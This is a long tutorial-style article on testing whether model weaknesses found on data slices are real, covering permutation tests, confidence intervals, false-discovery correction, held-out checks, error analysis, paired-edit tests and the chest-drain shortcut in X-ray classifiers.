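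The loan table is small enough to count every possibility. The model made three errors on 16 applicants, all of them on the nine men. Three errors can fall on 16 people in 560 ways, and 84 of those put all three among the men. If the errors fell at random, all three would land on men 15% of the time, so the difference between men and women is weak evidence that the model is worse on men.

The slice of European men had two errors among four applicants. If someone had named that slice in advance, it would have two or more errors by chance in 76 of the 560 arrangements, or 14%. But it came from the top of a list of ten slices, and in 241 arrangements at least one of the ten has an accuracy of 50% or less. If errors were purely random, a search of this table would therefore find such a slice 43% of the time.

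### An interval for one slice

A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the model's true accuracy on a slice. The method behind a 95% interval should capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The textbook version, the Wald interval, is

p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the measured accuracy, n is the support and z is 1.96 for 95%. It works badly for small slices and for accuracies near 100%. The model was right on all seven women in the loan table, so the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if seven cases had settled the matter. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmark results with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval captured the true value only 92.5% of the time.

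They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

(n·p + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z · √(n·p(1 − p) + z²/4)/(n + z²)

The centre of this interval is roughly the accuracy the slice would have with two extra successes and two extra failures. For the seven women it runs from 65% to 100%, and for the nine men from 35% to 88%. For a slice with a measured accuracy of 80%, it narrows as follows:

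| Support | 95% Wilson interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.4% to 91.9% | 33.5 points |
| 200 | 73.9% to 85.0% | 11.0 points |
| 2,000 | 78.2% to 81.7% | 3.5 points |

Ten times as much data makes the interval about a third as wide. The n in the formula counts only the instances used to calculate the rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of 2,000 texts, of which 300 contain what a classifier should find. If the classifier finds 88% of those 300, the interval runs from 83.8% to 91.2%, because n is 300, not 2,000. With only 30 such texts, it would run from 71.9% to 95.5%.

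Related instances carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If 200 questions cover 20 passages, ten per passage, and a model gets all ten right or all ten wrong on each passage, the evaluator has only 20 observations, and the interval should be about as wide as it would be for 20 independent questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters still gave intervals with the wrong coverage when data were scarce. Anglin found that accurate intervals needed two adjustments, one to the effective number of texts and one to the degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of writers.

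A small gap in a large slice can be stronger evidence of a real weakness than a large gap in a small one. In census data, *FreaAI* (2021) found 68.8% accuracy on a slice of 122 people defined by capital gains, and 79.7% on a slice of 8,538 people defined by age. The second slice had a much lower p-value. Its Wilson interval is less than two points wide, while the interval for the first runs from 60% to 76%.

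All these intervals assume that the evaluator chose the slice before seeing the results. They do not correct for a search.

### Shuffling the errors

A permutation test applies the counting argument from the loan table to a slice of any size. It leaves the slice alone and reassigns the model's errors to instances at random. With n instances and E errors in total, a slice of m instances receives exactly a errors with probability

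P(a) = C(m, a) · C(n − m, E − a) / C(n, E)

where C(m, a) is the number of ways to choose a things from m. The p-value is the total probability of every outcome with a gap at least as large as the observed one. If the evaluator would have reported a gap in either direction, both directions count. The error rate among men was 33 points higher than among women. All three errors falling on women would have produced a gap of 43 points, and that adds 35 arrangements, so the p-value rises from 15% to 119/560, or 21%.

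The test assumes that, if the slice made no difference, an error would be equally likely to occur on any instance. This is false for ten questions about one passage, so the evaluator should keep them together when shuffling.

The same shuffles can account for the search through many slices. After each shuffle, a program computes the gap for every slice and records the largest. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the biggest chance gap usually is. It also allows for overlap between slices, because shuffling leaves the slices unchanged. An observed gap larger than 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be due to the search. The 43% for the loan table is a result of this kind, using error rates instead of gaps.

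### The Benjamini-Hochberg correction

Comparing against the largest chance gap limits the familywise error rate, the probability of reporting even one false finding. This standard is strict when there are many candidate slices. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) describes a less strict alternative, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among those reported. An evaluator who sets this rate at 10% accepts that about one in ten reported slices may be due to chance.

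Some correction is necessary either way. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time when no slice is weak. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate in three steps, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses to flag groups that a model serves badly:

1. Sort the p-values of all m slices from smallest to largest.
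2. Find the largest rank r at which the p-value is no greater than r·q/m, where q is the chosen rate.
3. Report the slices at ranks 1 to r.

Suppose an evaluator tests ten slices with q at 0.10, and the four smallest p-values are these, with the other six all above 0.2:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.048 | 0.04 |

The third-smallest p-value is the largest one within its limit, so the evaluator reports the three slices with the smallest p-values, including the second, whose p-value is above its own limit. The evaluator would report four slices using uncorrected tests at 5%, and one using the Bonferroni correction, which sets the limit for every slice at q/m, or 0.01.

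The proof behind the procedure requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence, and slices usually overlap, so their tests may meet neither condition. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, showed that for right-or-wrong outcomes the guarantee still holds in large samples, however the groups overlap. Their proof treats the reference rate as known, but the method also worked well in experiments where they estimated it. They applied it to 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS, looking for groups with a false-positive rate more than five points above average. With the false discovery rate limited to 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25.

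Chung and colleagues chose α-investing over the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for SliceFinder because the slices SliceFinder tests first are more likely to be real problems, and Benjamini-Hochberg does not use that order.

### A second measurement on held-out data

Corrected p-values help an evaluator decide which slices to report, but the reported gaps are still too large because the search selects slices whose gaps are large partly by chance. Measuring the chosen slices again on held-out data removes this bias. In the simulations of *Valuing Winners*, using separate data for selection and estimation brought the bias close to zero but left a smaller sample for each step. When one option was clearly the best, the bias was small anyway, and splitting the data mostly added noise.

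Held-out data also reduce the multiple-testing problem. A program such as SliceLine may consider millions of slices, and correcting for all of them would leave little chance of finding anything. If it searches one half of the data and returns ten slices, the evaluator can test those on the other half and correct for only ten tests. Cherian and Candès suggest this two-stage approach when there are too many groups to list.

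### JANUS on 160 controlled questions

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested how such checks perform on a language model's errors. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions. It measures the performance gap between a slice and the data outside it, and then works in two stages.

On the first half of the data, it creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy applies to the same number of questions as the original property but has no real connection with the errors. For any threshold τ on the size of the gap, JANUS estimates the share of false findings as

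(L/K) · D(τ) / max(1, R(τ))

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R(τ) and D(τ) the numbers of each that reach the threshold. If six of ten real properties and eight of 200 decoys pass, the estimate is 0.05 × 8/6, or about 7%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this at or below 10%. On the held-out half, a property counts as confirmed if its gap has the same direction and is at least ten points.

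For the main test, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 documents containing tables of staff, projects and renewal codes, and asked it for one code. Some questions needed one lookup to get from a project to its code, and others needed a chain of three. The model answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the rest. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties:

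| Property | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Gap, first half | Gap, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | 67 | 48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 55 | 42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusing names | 70.0% | 31.4% | 44 | 34 |
| Long chain, confusing names | 62.5% | 27.5% | 27 | 42 |
| Long chain, tables written as running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | 27 | 30 |
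| Needed rows near the ends of the tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −25 | −30 |

The first five slices all involve long chains, so they count as one weakness. The model did better on the sixth, which Repantis and colleagues treat as specific to this experiment. When they repeated the analysis with 200 different splits of the same results, JANUS confirmed the long chain every time but the three-part combination only 132 times.

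They then tried two public benchmarks. The model answered 84 of 150 questions correctly on MuSiQue, where answers require combining facts from several paragraphs, and 56 of 115 on the shorter documents in LongBench v2. JANUS confirmed none of the seven properties on MuSiQue and none of the 41 on LongBench v2.

SliceLine, run on the same answers, returned slices with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2, compared with 44% and 51% overall. SliceLine could combine properties in ways that JANUS did not test, so JANUS did not show that these slices were false. However, in a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of ten points or more in the first half of the data. Only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out half.

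### Decoys compared with standard tests

Standard methods did as well as decoys on these data. Exact permutation tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction at 10% selected the same six properties on the controlled questions and none on the benchmarks.

Permutation tests with Benjamini-Hochberg also produced fewer false reports than decoys. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any finding would be false, and counted how often each method confirmed one. Decoys did so in 3.3% of runs for the controlled questions, 2.6% for MuSiQue and 8.5% for LongBench v2, compared with 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.4% for the permutation tests.

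The high figure for LongBench v2 comes partly from using too few decoys. If the gaps for 41 real properties and 100 decoys are all due to chance and similar in size, the largest gap will belong to a real property about 29% of the time. No decoy would then match that property, and JANUS would estimate the share of false findings as zero. Raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above the rate for the standard tests. For a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, an evaluator can run the exact permutation test and has little reason to use decoys.

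### Why "nothing confirmed" does not mean "no weak slice"

Power is the probability that a test detects a real weakness. Repantis and colleagues simulated data in which one property raised the error rate from 40% by a set amount, and ran JANUS 10,000 times for each amount. The table gives the share of runs that confirmed the weakness.

| Sample sizes modelled on | 5 points | 10 points | 15 points | Gap needed for 80% power |
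|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled questions | 0.9% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.0% | 3.7% | 9.7% | 36 to 37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 3.8% | 46 to 47 points |

An audit of this size would miss a 15-point weakness on some kind of MuSiQue question nine times out of ten. Finding no weak slices on the benchmarks is therefore little evidence that the model has no moderate weaknesses. The audit also didn't test properties missing from the list, or those the researchers had to exclude because too few questions fell on one side of the split.

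An evaluator can estimate the necessary sample in advance. Let δ be the true gap, c the smallest gap that counts as confirmed, p the error rate outside the slice and s the slice's share of the data. The number of held-out instances needed is roughly

n ≈ z²/(δ − c)² × [(p + δ)(1 − p − δ)/s + p(1 − p)/(1 − s)]

with z at 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. With c at ten points and p at 40%, a true gap of 20 points in a slice covering half the data needs about 70 held-out instances. A gap of 15 points needs about 280, and if the slice covers only 5% of the data, it needs nearly 1,500. These figures cover only the held-out check, and the slice must also pass the first stage. A true gap of exactly ten points would pass about half the time however much data the evaluator collected.

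To claim that a model has no serious weakness, an evaluator needs a bound on how badly it could do on any slice. Cherian and Candès compute such bounds for many overlapping groups at once by bootstrapping, or redrawing the test data at random with replacement and measuring how much the results change. In one artificial example, a model gave ranges meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The researchers could state with 95% confidence that the rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of a given length, and at least 83.0% in every interval twice as long. Certifying good performance also takes a lot of data. In one simulation with 100 held-out cases, a yes-or-no version of their method certified 14.5% of the groups that met the standard, compared with 71% when there were 1,600 cases.

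### New queries for patterns that a language model proposes

Evaluators can often get more data on a generative model by sending it new prompts. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, did this to check patterns proposed by language models, such as which dishes get longer recipes in French than in English. These language models had studied a target model's outputs and reported patterns without running statistical tests. When the researchers retested each pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that 40% to 95% of the patterns were false, depending on the method.

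They then spent half of each method's queries on finding patterns and half on testing them. The tests used e-values, which measure evidence and grow as p-values shrink. One way to convert a p-value to an e-value is e = κ · p^(κ − 1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. E-values from successive rounds of new queries can be multiplied, so two rounds that each give 5 combine to 25.

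A version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then reports the k patterns with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(k·α). Here K is the planned number of patterns and α is the permitted false discovery rate. With ten planned patterns and a rate of 10%, a single pattern needs an e-value of 100, but five patterns need only 20 each. The limit on the false discovery rate holds however the patterns are related. In the experiments, this procedure brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average.

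Part of that loss comes from having to fix K before the search. If an evaluator plans for 50 patterns but tests only ten, the threshold for each is five times as high as necessary. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, can use the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee, it limits how long the search can pursue any one pattern and restricts the information about earlier results available to the program that chooses the next test, or else applies a stricter correction. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods at the same 10% target.

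### Borrowing strength from related slices

Sometimes no more data exist for a slice. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 620 women over 80, only six of whom are Hispanic. Accuracy measured on those six alone is nearly useless.

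Shrinkage methods improve such estimates by pulling them towards a more stable value. A simple version is

estimate = M + [τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)] · (Z − M)

where Z is the slice's own result, M the average over slices, σ² the variance of single results and τ² the variance of true results between slices. Suppose M is a 20% error rate, σ² is 0.16 and true rates typically differ from the average by five points. A slice of six patients with three errors then gets an estimate of 22.6%, because six patients can hardly change what the evaluator already knew. A slice of 600 with 300 errors gets 47.1%.

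Herlihy and colleagues go further by pooling slices that share an attribute. Their regression estimates the rate for older Hispanic women partly from data on other women, other older patients and other Hispanic patients. In tests on the diabetes data, it was much more accurate than measuring each slice separately when slices had 25 or fewer patients. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and no less reliable, but those for false-negative rates were still very wide. The researchers concluded that the samples were too small to tell whether performance differed between slices, and warned against reading the result as evidence that it was equal.

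*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) also uses results from other organisations that have tested the same model. In a test of an income classifier across 50 US states and territories, sharing summary results between them roughly halved the typical error of the slice estimates and improved the estimates in all but two places. The basic method assumes that slices do not overlap, but the underlying model extends to overlapping ones, such as all women and women in their forties.

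Shrinkage makes slices look more alike than they are. Khodak and colleagues warn that this can lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness, and urge evaluators to examine confidence intervals as well as estimates. Printing each slice's raw result beside the adjusted one is also wise, because the adjustment would hide a serious weakness in a tiny slice.

### The order of steps for a defensible report

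The order matters because each choice made after seeing the errors gives luck another way in.

1. Fix the model, the scoring rule and the reference set, and decide the smallest gap that would matter in use.
2. Estimate how many instances a gap of that size requires. If the data fall short, collect more or test fewer and larger slices.
3. Split the data at random into a search half and a held-out half, keeping related instances, such as questions about one passage, on the same side.
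4. Search the first half with any method. Set all cut-offs for ages, lengths and other numbers there, and write down the final list of slices before opening the held-out half.
5. Run permutation tests on the held-out half and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to every slice on the list, including those that now look unimpressive.
6. For each slice that passes, report the support, the held-out gap and its confidence interval, along with the number of slices tested. List the others as "not confirmed", and state the smallest gap that the audit had an 80% chance of detecting.
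7. Use new data for any further round. Once the held-out results have influenced the choice of slices, they can no longer serve as an independent check.

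## What do individual instances show about what the model has learned?

A slice confirmed on held-out data shows where a model does worse, but not why. For example, a model that misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain may have learned to look for drains, or those patients' X-rays may be harder to read. Evaluators look for the reason in individual instances. They read errors and sort them into categories, change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes, and compare several models' answers to the same questions.

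### Reading and sorting errors

In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals, and how is it performed?*, Husain and Shankar (2025) describe the usual procedure for products built on language models. A developer collects representative traces, which are records of users' interactions with the system. A person reads them, writes free-form notes, and groups the notes into a list of ways the system fails. Notes on a shop's chatbot might include "quoted last year's returns policy" and "gave the old delivery charge", which both belong under "out-of-date information".

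Evaluators should make some decisions before they read the outputs. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 18 questions for an error analysis, including what counts as an error, how to sample the outputs, how many judges will assess them and whether the categories are fixed in advance. Sampling matters because a random sample of errors can support a statement such as "about 12% of the errors involve dates", while user complaints overrepresent the errors that users notice. Even with a random sample, finding 12 date errors among 100 errors gives a 95% Wilson interval from 7% to 20%.

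On the number to read, *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, from the same website as Husain and Shankar's guide, recommends at least 100 traces, and more for as long as new ones reveal or change a category. A short calculation shows what 100 can achieve. If a category makes up a share f of the errors, a random sample of n errors misses it completely with probability

(1 − f)^n

A random sample of 100 errors has a 5% chance of missing a category that makes up 3% of errors, and a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 1%. If the system works 80% of the time, a random sample of 100 traces contains only about 20 errors, and it will miss a category that makes up 5% of errors more than a third of the time. An evaluator looking for rare failures therefore needs to sample from the errors rather than from all traces.

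Sorting errors also separates those worth fixing from those that may have to be accepted. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) calls errors systematic if they share a cause, such as a medical term missing from a program's dictionary, so that one fix resolves many. Random errors, such as novel misspellings, have no common cause. The paper recommends documenting them and deciding whether the remaining error rate is acceptable.

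Developers increasingly use a language model to read individual instances, which is faster but can produce confident but wrong explanations. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) examined an automated analyser that explained the failures of a financial research agent. In one case, the analyser wrote that correcting a single decision would reverse the result of every later check on growth and earnings. In another run of the same task, the agent had already made the correct decision and still failed all eight checks. Someone reading only the first run would have had little reason to doubt the explanation.

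The error categories were also unstable. Given the same input twice, the analyser returned nine categories the first time and eight the second. Sorting the errors by which part of the system needed fixing gave nearly the same result both times, so that may be a safer basis for comparing errors from month to month.

### Why correct answers belong in the sample

A feature that appears in many errors may be just as common in the cases the model got right. An evaluator who looks only at the errors can also miss a feature that is more common in them than in the correct cases.

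In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found an example in a model that detects atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. They used slice discovery to find the groups of chest X-rays on which the model did worst and best. After looking at the images, they suspected that heart monitor cables explained the difference in performance, so they labelled 100 images from each group. The table gives the share of images in each group that showed cables.

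| Patients | Worst slice | Best slice |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

In the worst slice of ill patients, half the images show cables, compared with 99% in the best slice. An evaluator who read only the worst slice would probably have missed how low that is. Together, the four figures fit a model that treats cables as a sign of illness, since it does badly on healthy patients with cables and on ill patients without them.

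The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Olesen and colleagues are not radiologists, and they compared the two extremes, so the difference between typical errors and typical successes is probably smaller. Cables may also correlate with something else the model uses, such as how ill the patient is. To find out whether the model uses the cables themselves, someone would have to change them and leave the rest of the image alone.

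### Changing one detail at a time

A paired edit does this. The evaluator makes two inputs that differ in one controlled detail and compares the outputs. The best-known system of such tests for language is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*. They adapted it from behavioural testing in software engineering, which checks what a program does without looking at how it works inside. CheckList combines a list of language skills, such as handling negation or the order of events, with three types of test:

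- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. A model that rates the sentiment of a text should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing San Jose with Denver in a tweet about an airline.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output one way, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

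Invariance and directional expectation tests are paired edits, because each compares a model's outputs for an input and an edited copy. They don't require known answers, so an evaluator can run them on thousands of unlabelled tweets. A minimum functionality test checks each output against a known answer, but an evaluator can also write its sentences in pairs that differ in one detail. Templates produce many test sentences quickly. For example, "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" gives 1,000 sentences from five negations, ten verbs and twenty nouns.

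Suppose a model gives each tweet a probability of being positive and calls it positive above 2/3 and neutral between 1/3 and 2/3. A tweet that mentions "San Jose" gets 0.72, but the same tweet with "Denver" instead gets 0.58. The label changes from positive to neutral and the probability moves by 0.14. Ribeiro and colleagues count this as a failure because they require both a changed label and a shift of more than 0.1. A fall from 0.68 to 0.64 would also change the label, but they would treat the shift of 0.04 as negligible.

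They ran the tests in 2019 and 2020 on three commercial sentiment services and two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that had learned from film reviews. These are some of the failure rates, which are now of historical interest:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
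| Change a location | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |

An ordinary slice would have missed some of this. BERT was 91.5% accurate on the film reviews with a negation, only slightly below its 92.7% overall, yet it failed most of the sentences in the second row. A long review usually contains other clues to the writer's opinion, but the test sentences have few besides the negation.

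Paired edits can also separate two explanations of the same error. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a question-answering model sentences such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who the doctor was. If the model merely had trouble with "not", swapping the names or the profession should make little difference. The failure rates were:

| Profession | Right answer is a woman | Right answer is a man |
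|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 89.1% | 3.2% |
| Secretary | 4.0% | 60.5% |

The model was nearly always right when the answer fitted the stereotype and usually wrong when it didn't. The average of the four rates, 39%, would have looked like a moderate weakness with negation.

CheckList's list of skills seems to help people write good tests. In a two-hour experiment, 18 practitioners in three groups of six tested a model that recognises duplicate questions. The group without help found an average of 2.2 problems that they considered worth fixing. The group with the list found 5.5, and the group with both the list and templates found 6.2, so most of the gain came from the list. The team behind Microsoft's sentiment service tried the method for about five hours and found many previously unknown bugs in a product it already tested heavily.

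Passing such a test is weaker evidence about a model than failing it. The commercial services correctly labeled sentences like "I am a black woman" neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this shows only that the services are not unfair enough to fail a simple test. Failures also need interpretation. BERT and RoBERTa failed on over 95% of sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral, but they had been trained with only positive and negative labels.

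### Two models on the same instances

Accuracy doesn't show whether two models make the same errors. Two models that each get 900 of 1,000 instances right may share all 100 errors or none. If they share none, someone who could tell which model to believe on each instance would never be wrong. Combining the models gains nothing if their errors are identical.

*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) proposes matching models' predictions to each other before comparing them with the right answers. This sorts the predictions into those that all models share, those that some share and those unique to one model. In the paper's comparison of five models that identify dog breeds, VGG11 and EfficientNet had exactly the same average precision across breeds but rarely made the same predictions.

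The program SetMLVis turns each group into a bar that a user can click to see the images. In a small study, eight students compared models that detect objects. Three of the eight identified the two models with the most detections in common when they used SetMLVis, and none did with a standard tool. All eight used SetMLVis to find a pattern in a model's false alarms, compared with four who found it using the standard tool. The standard tool was better for exploring a single model.

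The same sorting shows what an update has broken. Suppose a new version raises the number of right answers from 900 to 920. Here are two ways that could happen:

| Result before and after | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 890 | 840 |
| Wrong, then right | 30 | 80 |
| Right, then wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Wrong both times | 70 | 20 |

Both updates add 20 right answers, but customers will see ten new failures after update A and 60 after update B. The statistical evidence also differs. McNemar's test, one of the methods in *EvalRx* (2026), a program for diagnosing and repairing models, ignores the instances whose result stayed the same. If the update made no overall difference, each changed instance would be as likely to get better as worse, like the toss of a coin. With b newly broken instances, f newly fixed ones, d = b + f and b no larger than f, the p-value is

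p = 2 × [C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, b)] / 2^d

The value, which is capped at 1, is about 0.002 for update A and about 0.11 for update B. The 20-point difference in right answers is therefore strong evidence of improvement for update A but weak evidence for update B.

An update doesn't cause every new failure, because language models often answer the same question differently when asked again. An evaluator should therefore also run the old version twice. If 50 answers go from right to wrong between those two runs, 60 after an update is unremarkable. Repeated failures on related instances are more worrying, and they can occur even when the overall score improves, as they did for the software-repair agent in the CASPER study. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) advises reading at least 100 new traces after any change of model or prompt, and 10 to 20 a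 week between changes.

### OpenEval and questions that may be faulty

An evaluator with results from many models can also examine the questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 benchmark items. Each record contains the original question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings and response, and the score. Each dataset has responses from between 11 and 252 models.

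The paper applies two standard measures from educational testing. An item's difficulty index, p, is the average share of the available marks that models earn on it, so, confusingly, a higher index means an easier item. Its discrimination, r, is the correlation between models' scores on the item and their total scores on all the other items. Take six invented models and two questions:

| Score on the other questions | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
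|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| Question 2 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Both questions have a difficulty index of 0.5. Question 1 has a discrimination of 0.88, which is good for a test question. Question 2 has a discrimination of −0.88, which suggests that its answer key is wrong and the better models are losing marks for correct answers.

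The researchers calculated both measures for 567 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, using 66 models from before November 2023. They did the same for 1,000 items from its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, using 72 models from after June 2024. The 144 hardest MMLU items, about a quarter of the sample, had an average discrimination of −0.02, so as a group they did not separate stronger models from weaker ones. The equivalent MMLU-Pro items averaged only 0.06, although experts had reviewed that benchmark.

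Low discrimination is a reason to read an item, but it doesn't prove that the item is faulty. The wording may be ambiguous, the key may be wrong, or the text may contain a clue unrelated to the skill being tested. But the item may also be a good test of a skill that few other items require. Items can also be too easy. Models earned an average of at least 80% of the marks on 373 of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, so much of the benchmark is now too easy for them.

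The estimates do not depend heavily on any one developer's models. In a larger group of 122 models, removing each developer's models in turn gave discrimination values that correlated at about 0.99 with the originals. However, models from different developers often share training data, so 122 models don't provide 122 independent pieces of evidence about a question.

OpenEval also revealed a benchmark that may measure the wrong thing. An item in Task 15 of bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles, might state that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then ask what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped the items that the same models tended to get right or wrong, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the items measured only deduction, the animal in the answer should not matter. Part of each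 model's score therefore seems to reflect which animals it tends to name.

Publishing items makes them more likely to end up in training data, which would inflate later scores. The paper proposes holding some items back, restricting access to registered researchers, or delaying publication. It also argues that published records help outsiders detect such leaks.

### The collapsed lungs without a drain

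The best-studied attempt to infer what a model has learned by examining its errors involves the chest drains mentioned earlier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a drain. A radiologist then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

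The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected how well the model detected cases that doctors had already treated. The model was far less reliable on untreated collapsed lungs, which can be fatal.

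The gap alone doesn't show that the model had learned to recognise drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had expected a gap because the dataset had more scans with drains, drains are easy to see, and the labels on those scans were better. Any of these could produce the difference between 0.94 and 0.77.

Olesen and colleagues trained new models on CXR14 and on a second collection, CheXpert, and found that the models were more confident of a collapsed lung when a drain was present. This was true in patients who had the condition and, on CheXpert, in those who did not. If drains only marked the more obvious collapsed lungs, they should not raise the models' confidence in patients whose lungs had not collapsed.

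The drains may also explain why such models did better on one sex than the other even when trained on equal numbers of men and women. Among CheXpert patients without a collapsed lung, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. AUC differed significantly between the sexes on the ordinary test set, but not on one with equal shares of drains. A slice defined by sex had been weak partly because men and women were treated differently. However, a non-significant result does not prove that the gap has gone, and the drain labels are uncertain. In the labels that Olesen and colleagues used for CXR14, 49.5% of men and 42.8% of women with a collapsed lung had a drain, far below the 80% in the earlier study.

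The most direct way to see what a model has learned is to change one feature of an image and compare the model's predictions before and after. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor et al., 2023) used an image generator to remove the collapsed lung from an X-ray while leaving the drain in place. Ordinary editing tools often removed the drain as well, because the generator had also learned to associate the two. RadEdit therefore uses one mask for the area to change and another for the area to protect. The real test set contained only 16 images with a drain and no collapsed lung, while editing produced 628.

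A classifier trained on data in which drains nearly always accompanied collapsed lungs was 93.3% accurate on the ordinary test set but only 17.9% accurate on images edited to remove the collapsed lung. It still reported a collapsed lung in about four out of five of the edited images. Traces of the editing might have confused it, so the researchers ran a second classifier, which had learned to outline both collapsed lungs and drains. Its accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%. Poor editing could explain a drop of that size, but not the first classifier's drop of 75 points.

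Pérez-García and colleagues edited images for a different classifier from the one in the 2019 study, so their result shows that a model can rely on drains this heavily but doesn't prove that the earlier one did. Given that result and the confidence scores from models trained on CXR14, the shortcut is still the most likely explanation in the 2019 study. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses the same case to test ways of stopping models from relying on drains. It builds training data in which 75% of patients with collapsed lungs have a drain.

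### Four explanations of a weak slice

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the data without being a reason for it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, including pen marks in photographs of skin lesions and the patient's position in scans for COVID-19. But a slice can also be weak because the model saw too few examples of it, because the labels are wrong or because the cases are hard for anyone. Each explanation predicts a different result when the evaluator intervenes:

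| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading shortcut | Add or remove the suspected feature and keep the rest of the input fixed | The output follows the feature |
| Too little training data | Retrain with more examples from the slice, and separately with as many random examples | The slice improves much more with its own examples |
| Wrong labels | Let experts relabel cases without seeing the model's answers, then rescore and retrain | Accuracy recovers with the corrected labels |
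| Inherently hard cases | Give the same inputs to experts and to models trained on other data | They fail on the same cases |

The paired edit should come before retraining, because more data can also stop a model relying on a shortcut. Extra X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs would both fill a gap in the training data and weaken the link between drains and the diagnosis, so an evaluator who only retrained the model would not know which of the two had helped.

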